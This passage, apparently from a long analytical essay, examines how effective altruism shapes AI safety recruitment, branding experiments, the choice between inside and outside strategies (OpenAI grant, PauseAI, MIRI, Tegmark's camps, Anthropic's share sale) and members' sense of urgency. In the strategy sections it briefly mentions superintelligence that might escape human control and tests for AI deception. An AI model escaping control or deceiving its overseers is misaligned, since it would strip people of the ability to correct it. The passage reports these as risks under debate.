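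The four activities clearly help with recruitment. On the forums, a beginner can read the latest research, and sometimes argue with the person who did it, years before she could attend an academic conference. Career advice helps her turn an interest into a plan. Forecasts give her a reason to hurry, as the 7.6% figure seems to have done for Hassan. A prize can attract someone who wants the money or likes the problem but doesn't want to join anything.

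The last kind of person doesn't fit easily into the idea of a single community. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed mentioned computer science professors who used Future Fund grants to get out of a semester's teaching. They treated the money like any other grant and didn't look into the beliefs behind it. Ahmed takes this as a sign of how an insular group extends its reach, and she may be right, but these professors haven't obviously joined anything. The community is smaller than its grants suggest unless they count as members, in which case it is large but its members don't have much in common.

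Ahmed also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. This is a fairly pure form of collective identity, since they felt they belonged without being fully persuaded. It suggests that friends and good company bring in some people the arguments alone would not.

Starting from the Future Fund probably made the community look more united than AI safety as a whole. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, and a study that begins with the people he funded will tend to find others like him. It could easily miss an engineer who transferred to a safety team inside Google. Ahmed is also a critic of the community, and her study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on ideology and the concentration of power in AI. This is no reason to doubt her account of what people read and where they posted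 it, but it does call for more caution about the claim that all of it forms one coherent whole.

Her other complaint is about the quality of the research. Much of the work on the forums has not been peer reviewed, and members quickly build on one another's work because they feel the problem is urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the milder criticism that by setting up their own system, researchers escaped academia's baggage but may have given up some of its strengths. Navaie (2026) offers a little evidence in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded all the papers himself. He also coded no papers from the rest of machine learning for comparison, so the problem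 may affect the whole discipline and have little to do with how AI safety recruits.

### People who leave

People who were put off are harder to find than people who stayed. 34th Street Magazine found two, and neither seems to have objected to the name. One was a co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto. The Centre for Effective Altruism had funded her club and put her in touch with mentors, whom she found rather too keen on making converts. She liked the ideas but resigned because, she said, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

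The other, whom the magazine calls Alice to protect her, had been at the Atlas Fellowship. At a party on the last night, an instructor who had learned she was a feminist took her aside to test her reasoning. He set a timer on his phone and suggested that biological differences might explain why men did better in logical pursuits and in effective altruism. She was in tears by the time the timer went off. Two other men had also challenged her views during the programme, and afterwards she kept her distance from the movement. Hassan thinks a movement that wants radical moral progress has to let people discuss strange and offensive ideas. Alice thought the men mostly wanted to show they were cleverer than she was.

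Two people can't show how common such experiences are. But Alice would just as surely have left an AI safety programme with a different name and the same instructor. Changing a name helps only with people who leave, or never join, because of the name. Men heavily outnumber women among alignment researchers, so the other reasons people leave or never join deserve at least as much attention.

### What the public thinks of the names

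Rethink Priorities has run the most direct tests of the names. It published three pilot experiments in November 2024, after effective altruists had argued about the names for years with almost no data. Open Philanthropy partly funded the experiments and recommended a grant of $88,240, according to its *Rethink Priorities effective altruism brand strategy research*.

In the first experiment, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they would like a movement that gave resources to each. Every cause had a moderate description and a more controversial one, and each person saw one of the two at random. For AI, the moderate version was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial version mentioned human extinction. People generally preferred the moderate versions. The wording made a large difference for farmed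 animals and for the welfare of digital minds. It made hardly any difference for pandemics, even though the controversial version mentioned the destruction of humanity, so talk of catastrophe doesn't always put people off.

The second experiment separated the names from the ideas. Rethink Priorities divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One saw only names, such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction", another saw only descriptions of what the names meant, and the third saw both. Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, presumably because they didn't know what the names meant. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three groups, while "longtermism" did badly in all three.

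The third is the most useful for comparing AI safety with effective altruism. About 1,200 British adults saw names together with descriptions and rated them from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). AI safety averaged 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95. Effective giving averaged 5.65, with effective altruism close to it, and longtermism came last with 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism and 61% would rate it above effective giving. AI safety was also near the top of the topics people wanted to learn more about.

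The British public therefore liked both AI safety and effective altruism, and liked AI safety somewhat more. The gap between them is much smaller than the gap between either one and longtermism, so an advocate probably gains a good deal more by dropping the word "longtermism" than by dropping "effective altruism".

Rethink Priorities invited people to bet on six of the results, and bettors favoured the wrong answer on four. In three of those four, they expected effective altruism or effective giving to beat a risk-related cause such as AI safety, but the risk-related cause won. Rethink Priorities chose the questions after it knew the answers, so the bets don't fairly measure how badly people forecast in general, but they should make recruiters less sure of their instincts.

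*Framing EA* (Moss, October 2025) reports tests of slogans that the Centre for Effective Altruism was considering for its website. A survey of 1,453 American adults found that slogans with the phrase "doing good better", the title of a book by MacAskill, made people less interested in effective altruism and less inclined to support it. Because the slogans also differed in other ways, the researchers ran a second test with 1,006 people and two pairs of slogans that differed only in using "doing good better" or "do the most good". "Do the most good" did clearly better in both pairs.

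One commenter thought "doing good better" sounded like a criticism of whatever good the reader was already doing. Another pointed out that the phrase was partly meant to discourage committed members from pushing themselves until they burned out, so the more attractive slogan might be worse for the people it attracted. It mattered much less whether the website called effective altruism a philosophy, a movement or a project. All these slogans were for effective altruism, so we can't tell from the tests whether someone worried about AI would do better not to mention effective altruism.

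None of the experiments measured whether anyone joined anything. Rating AI safety six out of seven is easy, and most of the people who did so will never apply for a fellowship. A field of a few thousand specialists doesn't recruit average adults anyway. It needs a small number of unusual people, and they may like a name that doesn't appeal to anyone else. Moss found no sign that age, sex or being a student changed the effect of "doing good better". That is mildly reassuring, but the students who go to a meeting about trachoma surgery may respond differently from students in general. The average person's response matters much more to an organisation like PauseAI, or to anyone who wants votes for a law.

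There are other reasons to be cautious about the British study. Each person rated all the names, one after another, which encourages comparisons that people don't make when they see a single poster. The results also depend on the descriptions. A reply to Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* cited an earlier test by Rethink Priorities in which messages about longtermism did about as well as messages about existential risk, and messages about AI risk did rather poorly. That test predated ChatGPT and compared whole messages instead of names, so either difference might explain why the results differ.

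All the results also predate the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in 2026. The many people who gave neutral answers in 2024 had probably never heard of it, and people with no opinion can form one quickly. Americans' ratings of "effective altruism" may now depend a good deal on what they think of the president, but nobody seems to have repeated the tests since the attacks.

### Recruiting on existential risk instead

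Claire Zabel made the best-known case for recruiting people to AI safety without effective altruism. She led the team at Open Philanthropy that funded the growth of the longtermist community, so she was arguing against the approach her colleagues had mostly used. She wrote it as a memo in July 2022 and published it as her personal view in June 2023.

Many people like her, she recalled, had first become effective altruists, then longtermists, and had come to AI last, so they naturally tried to lead others along the same route. But if they woke up one morning with no memory of that route and learned that AI might soon kill everyone, they would try to get help by just telling people about the danger, as Alexander had also suggested, rather than by first teaching them moral philosophy.

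Zabel worried that the longer route was losing good people who found effective altruism too utilitarian or didn't see themselves as do-gooders. She also thought it was slightly dishonest to invite people to explore how to do the most good when the recruiter already expected them to end up in AI safety. And she suspected that effective altruists overrated their own pitch because it had worked on them and attracted people whose company they enjoyed. She wanted to keep recruiting through effective altruism but shift a moderate share of the effort away from it for a few years and see what happened.

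She acknowledged the strongest evidence against her view. In 2022 she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity risks who had come in through concern about existential risk alone, and a surprising number who had come through effective altruism. But recruiters had spent most of a decade talking about effective altruism, so naturally many recruits had come that way. Judging which pitch worked better would require knowing how many people heard each and how many of those stayed. By the time she published the memo, she thought the pattern had already weakened.

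It has probably weakened further since. *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* observes that many people now working on AI risk and pandemics aren't much motivated by the long-term future, though others still call these causes longtermist. BlueDot and the mathematicians' invitation are roughly what Zabel asked for.

Some effective altruists replied that introducing people to moral philosophy first is useful because of whom it selects. Someone who joins to do the most good will, ideally, keep asking whether AI safety is still the best way to do it and whether her own project helps, while someone who joins because she is afraid of AI has less reason to ask. One commenter suggested that if the movement had settled on a single cause in the early 2010s and stopped teaching its principles, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. If priorities changed that much once, they may change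 again, as Zabel agreed. For instance, the welfare of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing misaligned AI, and people who had joined only to prevent extinction would be less help with that.

This is a good argument as long as effective altruists really do keep asking. Koehler discussed 80,000 Hours' turn to AI with a critic who feared that people would lose sight of the good they had set out to do. She saw some worrying signs, but she had also met people in AI safety who questioned whether the prevailing view of what to do was best for the world. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, written after conversations with about 75 people on five fellowships, reports that some of these conversations drifted towards basic questions such as how hard alignment is. Neither Koehler nor the other writer counted how many of the questioners were effective altruists. An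 engineer with no interest in charity might ask such questions just as often because she doesn't want to waste her career.

How much recruiters should look for effective altruists' habits of mind may depend on the job. A grantmaker who chooses between projects, or an adviser who chooses between causes, needs to keep asking what does the most good. A programmer who builds a good test for deceptive behaviour has done something useful whatever her reasons for joining, so recruiters probably needn't worry much about those habits when filling a job like hers.

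### Whether belonging makes people act

Recruiters might still want newcomers to feel part of a movement, because people who identify with a group are more likely to act for it. The standard evidence is a 2008 meta-analysis by the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears, which combined 182 results from earlier research on collective action such as protests and petitions. They compared three possible motives: a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed, and identification with the group. Each had a medium-sized correlation with action, about 0.38 for identity, 0.35 for injustice and 0.34 for the belief in success, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

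A correlation of 0.38 between group identity and action is respectable for psychology, but identity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in action. The rest comes from everything else, including the other two motives, free time, and whether a friend asked. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 62% of the people who identify with a group more than average will also act more than average, compared with 50% if there were no link.

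People who identified with a movement, such as the women's movement, were more likely to act than people who identified only with the wider group it spoke for, such as women. This may matter for AI risk, because the wider group is all of humanity, and hardly anyone protests because they identify as human. If identity is going to motivate people to act on AI risk, it will probably have to be identity as a member of a smaller group, which could be effective altruism, PauseAI or a profession.

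The correlation doesn't show whether identity leads to action or action leads to identity. People who go to a protest often come away feeling that they belong, so action can produce identity. Something else, such as having close friends in the movement, may produce both. Some of the studies were experiments that changed how strongly people identified with a group, and van Zomeren and his colleagues concluded that identity does affect action. But feeling part of a group for half an hour in a laboratory is very different from spending years in conferences and shared houses. Many of the studies also measured what people said they were willing to do, and most concerned groups with a grievance of their own, so they are an imperfect guide to people who fear future AI.

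The meta-analysis also provides no evidence about the people an identity keeps out. Suppose 1,000 people hear about AI risk through effective altruism, 50 join, and 20 of those do something useful. A plainer appeal might draw 150 people with weaker loyalties. If one in six of them did something useful, that would be 25 people, but if one in ten did, it would be 15. The better choice depends on how many people join and what share of them do something useful, and researchers have not measured either for AI safety. BlueDot could partly answer the question by advertising the same course in two ways, choosing at random who sees which, and checking two years later what everyone who enrolled was doing.

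## How ties to effective altruism affect the choice of strategy

People who want to reduce the risk from AI can work in or with AI companies and governments (an inside strategy) or press them through public campaigns and protest (an outside strategy). Effective altruists have mostly preferred the inside strategy. Some critics say this is because their friends, jobs and money are there, but effective altruists may also have sincerely concluded that it works better.

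### The case for each strategy

The main argument for working inside AI companies is that they have the most advanced models, and somebody has to make those models safe whether or not anyone slows the companies down. Employees can find faults before a model reaches the public, and they can put pressure on their managers. Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI researchers had a lot of bargaining power because companies were competing for a small supply of them. In April 2018, for instance, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract.

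Belfield also thought that researchers could influence governments as recognised experts, most easily while the issue was new and the terms of the debate were unsettled. He expected this opportunity to shrink. Employees will also lose bargaining power if AI systems come to do most of the research.

The main argument for working outside AI companies is that a company that stops developing AI on its own will probably fall behind its rivals. Only governments can stop all the companies at once, and they are unlikely to do it unless voters demand it. Campaigners also worry that safety researchers make a reckless company look responsible. Some effective altruists have proposed attaching a moral stigma to AI research because they doubt that laws alone could stop it.

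Both strategies can backfire. A safety researcher may help her company build dangerous AI sooner, and a campaigner may make AI risk a partisan issue or help pass a bad law. In the EA Forum thread *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, one commenter agreed that public advocacy was risky but pointed out that quiet work is risky too, because researchers might keep making small advances in understanding and supervising AI and still achieve too little.

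Ties to effective altruism could lead people to favour working from the inside, for four reasons. Effective altruists often have friends or partners at AI companies and may want jobs there themselves. The groups they might campaign with depend on a few funders. Effective altruists also respect expertise and careful argument, so they may think protests are a poor way to persuade people. And someone who privately wants AI stopped may keep quiet for fear of looking extreme.

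But the movement's identity can also lead people to support slowing AI down. A founder of Mechanize complained on the EA Forum that many effective altruists now treated slowing AI down as central to who they were. He said that a prominent member had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting an AI company.

### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is the best-documented early attempt at an inside strategy. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares, and it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money.

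Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and employed leading researchers. In its view, only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such an organisation could offer safety researchers good jobs and make their subject respectable. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk, and that reasoning looks sound in hindsight.

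The personal ties were unusually close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the page announcing the grant, but a few months later it generally stopped publishing such disclosures and kept them internal.

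It's hard to tell how much these friendships mattered. In 2017 few people understood both AI and its risks, so a funder who wanted good advice would probably have taken it from friends. Most of the written argument would also have made sense to a stranger. But it relied on the judgement that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned with us", which a stranger might have made more cautiously.

Commenters also dispute the effects of the grant. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had discussed it with Karnofsky thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the money, but that it would probably have had to raise its next round of funding before 2019. Another commenter replied that the important question was whether OpenAI would have done well enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft before its money ran out. OpenAI has said that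 its non-profit raised about $130 million in total donations, so this grant supplied nearly a quarter.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included the former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A board seat evidently gave much less power over OpenAI than it seemed to on paper.

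### The pause letter, PauseAI and MIRI

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. No laboratory paused, but the letter got a great deal of publicity, and some observers credited it with making governments take the subject more seriously.

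The institute was unusually free to publish such a letter because it didn't need money from effective altruism's main funder. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given the institute tokens worth about $665 million. This fits the idea that dependence on a few donors discourages public campaigning, though it is only one case. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the institute, signed the letter even though he had led Anthropic's first funding round, which fits less well with the idea that investments in AI companies keep people quiet.

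The pause letter also shows how respect for experts can shape an outside strategy without preventing it. The letter was a public demand, but much of its force came from the professors who signed it. AI researchers had already been signing open letters for years. Belfield counts more than 8,000 signatures on a 2015 letter about safe and beneficial AI, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers who signed one about autonomous weapons. Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little.

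PauseAI began two months later with far fewer professors. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht and put his job as a chief executive on hold. He had started worrying after he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book that effective altruists often recommend, but he had no career in an AI company to protect. PauseAI's members want an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy, and want governments to allow the training of powerful general systems only when developers can guarantee safety.

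PauseAI first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, in May 2024, protests took place in thirteen countries, and in San Francisco some people held signs urging OpenAI's staff to quit. Holding such a sign would be awkward for someone whose housemate worked at OpenAI. Gaensbauer, writing on the EA Forum, argued that recent years had shown how badly effective altruists underestimated the public. He acknowledged that many of the forum's users doubted PauseAI's methods, but he thought its members had at least not given in to hopelessness.

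No large funder seems to have explained publicly why it does or doesn't support protest groups. Karnofsky's worry in 2016 that publicity could lead to bad regulation probably comes closest. Open Philanthropy gave another possible reason in a note to its OpenAI grant, where it was wary of supplying too much of any organisation's budget, partly because people might then hold it responsible for what the organisation did. Almost any large donor would have this problem with a small protest group, and would particularly dislike being held responsible for a protest that went wrong.

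The LessWrong post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims that far less money goes into stopping the race to superintelligence than into making AI safe during the race. Its author, who wants more work on stopping the race, didn't know whether Open Philanthropy opposed that goal or was just uncomfortable supporting something outside respectable opinion.

FTX's collapse may also partly explain why effective altruists were slow to enter politics. A commenter who was involved in the first serious attempts to influence American policy, between 2020 and 2022, blamed the collapse for most of the inactivity in the next two years. Bankman-Fried had backed those attempts, and his disgrace tainted them.

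MIRI's strategy is the hardest to explain by social ties. MIRI had taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and its researchers had known people at the AI companies for years. Yet in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international ban.

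MIRI's staff changed strategy because they had become more pessimistic about alignment. But they also had less to lose by then, because younger, more hopeful researchers had taken over much of their influence within effective altruism. Some readers thought the book was weak on politics. One complained that Yudkowsky left others to work out how governments would agree to a treaty broader than any before it while Russia was fighting a major war and China might soon start one.

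### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divided people who say they belong to the AI safety community into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think somebody will inevitably build it, whether because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B think nobody should race, because superintelligence might escape control or kill everyone. Tegmark observed that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for new medicines.

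People from both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The institute's 2025 statement divided them because it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did.

An employee of one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. This is one unnamed person's account, but it is direct evidence that fear for a career can keep someone who already agrees from signing. A researcher at OpenAI replied that colleagues who signed would come to no harm. As far as he knew, nobody there had suffered for supporting an earlier California bill to regulate AI. Others pointed out that he couldn't speak for future managers or employers. Tegmark's solution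 was to let people promise to sign once a certain number of their colleagues had done so.

The OpenAI researcher also disagreed with the statement itself. He thought nobody could define superintelligence clearly enough to ban it, and that a ban would drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark had already answered the complaint about definitions, arguing that campaigners should first win broad support for a ban and then leave the wording to experts and legislators.

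Many readers objected to the post's title. One argued that someone who might have quietly changed her mind will hold her view more firmly if told she is on the wrong side. He gave the example of climate change, saying that Americans doubted it more as the evidence grew because it had become a question of identity. Another commenter replied that this was a very American example and that most countries had avoided such a split. A defender of the post said that the phrase "AI safety community" had hidden a real conflict between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who want to build it.

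Several commenters said they belonged in neither camp. One wanted strong international coordination but also wanted safety research in case that failed, and he didn't think a relatively responsible company should stop on its own. Another proposed a third group for people who are unsure which approach will work and want both to have enough money. A critic called this group fake because he believed nearly everyone who claimed to be in it really supported racing. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had funded technical research, public education and work that might lead to international agreements.

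Tegmark's camps therefore describe two policies better than two groups of people. They may come to describe the groups more accurately as people choose sides, which is what his critics feared.

### Whether effective altruists are too close to the AI industry

Williams thinks effective altruists can't be the ones to stop the AI industry because they are too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. His worry about handing over the future resembles Hendrycks's criticism of utilitarians, and much the same replies apply to it. Anthropic is the obvious test of whether effective altruists are too close to the companies.

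Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025.

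Joe Carlsmith followed in November of that year. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led the team that investigated how soon AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", a description the company rejects. The description may have been fair in 2021, but Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and most of them can't have come from the small circle that started it.

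The money is a better reason for concern. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). The company will keep that money to spend, but it has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, which would be worth about $50 billion at a market value of $1 trillion. That is fifty times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026, though only part of the donated money will go to AI safety.

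The company was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading, but within nine days its value had fallen back towards $1 trillion. On paper, the 5% pledge lost up to $38 billion. A ban on superintelligence would presumably lower the share price much further. An organisation that hopes for a donation from Anthropic's staff therefore has a financial reason not to campaign for a ban, even if no donor ever mentions a ban. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, says that a "bunch" of the newly rich employees are effective altruists or at least curious about the movement, but doesn't say how many.

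One reply to Williams is that people with ties to the movement are already campaigning against Anthropic. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Former employees make persuasive campaigners because they have seen the companies from within, so some careers inside AI companies end up helping the outside strategy.

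The Center for AI Safety organised a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates. The center received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. It also started AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Williams's article. Effective altruists therefore helped fund the organisation behind some of the sharpest criticism of them, and their funding evidently didn't prevent that criticism.

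Ordinary effective altruists also seem less attached to the companies than Williams suggests. In an informal EA Forum poll of just 39 people, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or threshold was reached. Only 5% wanted to speed AI up in a safe American laboratory. A forum user who had stopped calling himself an effective altruist over this issue replied that none of the voters represented Open Philanthropy or any other large donor, and that the movement's money and influence still favoured racing. He and the voters could both be right, since large donors are not a representative sample of the movement.

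In a different defence, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed and its rivals copy it. If that works, effective altruists were right to stay close to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks opinions of Anthropic depend largely on how hard people think the safety problem is. Anthropic looks very good if good management and sincere concern for safety are enough, but if the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whoever is in charge.

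### Whether people simply judge the odds differently

The whole disagreement over strategy might come from different expectations about AI risk and the chances of a treaty, rather than from ties to effective altruism. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, describes two plans instead of two camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. People who expect the race to end in catastrophe mostly work on Plan 1. People who think a modest safety effort will probably be enough, or that a treaty is hopeless, mostly work on Plan 2.

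A hypothetical example shows how much people's estimates of the odds alone can affect their choice of strategy. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist have the same values, each have $100 million to give, and agree that a $100 million campaign would raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe if the race continues | 10% | 90% |
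| Risk if a treaty stops the race | 5% | 40% |
| Share of the race's risk that $100 million of research removes | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fall in risk from research | 0.2 points | 0.09 points |
| Fall in risk from the campaign | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |

The optimist should fund research, which by her estimates does four times as much good as the campaign, while the pessimist should fund the campaign, which by his estimates does more than five times as much good as research. Both conclusions follow from these estimates, whether or not either person has a friend at Anthropic.

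The example also shows why it matters how much money each plan already receives. If donors have already paid for the most useful research, another $100 million might remove only 1/500 of the race's risk. The optimist's gain from research then falls to 0.02 points, and she should pay for the campaign too. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes this argument in general terms, and its author was puzzled that so few optimists accepted it.

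The post's explanation is partly social. Some people want to build superintelligence because it would make them important, and they have persuaded themselves that they would do it most safely. Sincere people who work on Plan 2 share offices and friends with them and gradually pick up their reluctance to support a treaty. A commenter added other biases that could have the same effect, including desire for wealth, fear of looking weird in front of friends, and a wish to feel in control.

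The same commenter had talked at length with people who worked on Plan 2 and thought many of them were sincere. Some had followed the whole argument that alignment is hard and weren't convinced. They thought, for example, that developers might be able to keep AI willing to accept correction as long as they didn't make it too powerful. Others feared that a long pause would become unstable or require a stifling bureaucracy.

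How people judge the odds probably explains much of their choice between strategies, and it explains MIRI's change of direction better than friendship does. It can't explain why Tegmark's informant agreed with the statement but didn't sign it. It also doesn't easily explain why so few alignment researchers campaign for a pause when most of those AE Studio surveyed supported one, though some may think they are better at research than at campaigning.

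The two explanations are also hard to separate because people form their opinions about the odds partly by talking to friends and colleagues. A useful study would ask safety researchers for their estimates before they joined an AI company and again two years later, and compare them with similar researchers who went elsewhere. If those who joined became more optimistic, that would suggest working at a company changes people's estimates, whereas greater optimism from the start would suggest optimists choose the companies.

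### Whether radical campaigners help moderate ones

The two strategies also affect each other. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's militant wing on its moderates the "radical flank effect." Militants can help moderates by making them look reasonable, so that officials prefer to deal with them. Militants can also hurt moderates by making the public dislike everyone connected with the cause.

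In the classic 1984 study, Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose greatly in the 1960s as militant Black groups became prominent, apparently because foundations and companies wanted to support an alternative. But much else happened in American politics in those years, so the timing doesn't prove that the militants caused the rise.

Experiments avoid that problem. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with about 2,800 participants. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one. Radical tactics such as destroying property had this effect, but radical aims did not. A real protest provides similar evidence. Researchers surveyed the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway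 in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%.

Violence seems more dangerous for a movement. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared about a hundred mass nonviolent campaigns and found that an armed wing made no clear difference to success on average, but tended to reduce participation. Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s moved some white American voters towards the Republicans.

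Nobody seems to have run such a study on AI. If the experiments' results hold for AI, PauseAI's demand for a halt won't by itself make a law on testing models look moderate, because radical aims had no such effect. Stop AI, a separate group, is more likely to have that effect because its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The public also has to be able to tell the groups apart. That is harder when opponents call everyone worried about AI risk a doomer or an effective altruist, and one person's violence could then hurt the reputations of researchers who have never been to a protest.

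### The split between safety and ethics researchers

A strong identity may also limit whom advocates can work with. AI ethicists look like natural allies because they also want to restrain AI companies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified each by whether it contained terms typical of safety research, ethics research or both. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, contained both. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same category.

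They also traced chains of co-authors from one field to the other. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. The two fields are therefore further apart than chance would make them, though not enormously.

Roytburg and Miller put more weight on how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration has little to do with the split between the two groups. It arises because most researchers write only a paper or two, and a few prolific people connect everybody.

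The 83% figure probably exaggerates the split as well. The study labels researchers by the terms in their papers, so two people who write a paper together are more likely to end up in the same category because they share its terms. Different methods could also keep the groups apart, since a researcher who tests models for deception may have little technical reason to write a paper with one who studies biased hiring. Roytburg and Miller say that effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety, but they didn't record whether any of the researchers belonged to it.

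The reaction to the pause letter is more direct evidence that identity can prevent an alliance. The Future of Life Institute's reasons for a pause included propaganda and the loss of jobs, and many ethicists worry about both. Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known AI ethicists, and several colleagues still criticised the letter for dwelling on a science-fiction future instead of present harms. Gebru had attacked effective altruism by name in *Wired* a few months earlier, so she had reason to distrust the people behind the letter. But she and her colleagues also wanted different rules, chiefly to make companies open and accountable about the systems they were already selling, and they might well have refused to sign the letter no matter who had written it.

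## How shared identity affects the sense of urgency

People's estimates of the danger largely explain which strategy they choose. People in the AI safety community tend to put the risk of catastrophe higher than outsiders do and to expect very capable AI sooner. This may be because worried people join, because members pick up worry from one another, or because members have learned things that outsiders haven't.

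### Selection, influence and knowledge

Suppose an outsider meets a roomful of alarmed people and wonders whether she should be alarmed too. If they are alarmed because of something they know, she should find out what it is and probably move towards their view. If most of them became alarmed because the others were, a hundred of them may deserve little more weight than the two or three who first worked it out. If they were alarmed before they joined, she can learn very little from their number, because people who heard the same arguments and weren't convinced didn't join. The arguments may still be good, but she will have to judge them herself.

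In principle, researchers could tell these explanations apart. If selection is the explanation, members were already worried when they joined and would have stayed about as worried without joining. If it is influence, their worry grows after they join, even in a year with no important news, and moves towards the views of respected members. If it is knowledge, their worry also grows after they join, but outsiders who learn the same facts without meeting any members become just as worried.

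All three can affect one person. A frightening article leads a programmer to sign up for a course, where she learns how companies train AI systems and how little anyone understands the result. Then she moves into a shared house where everybody expects AGI by 2029. After two years she is much more worried than her old colleagues, and she probably couldn't say how much of the difference comes from living in the house.

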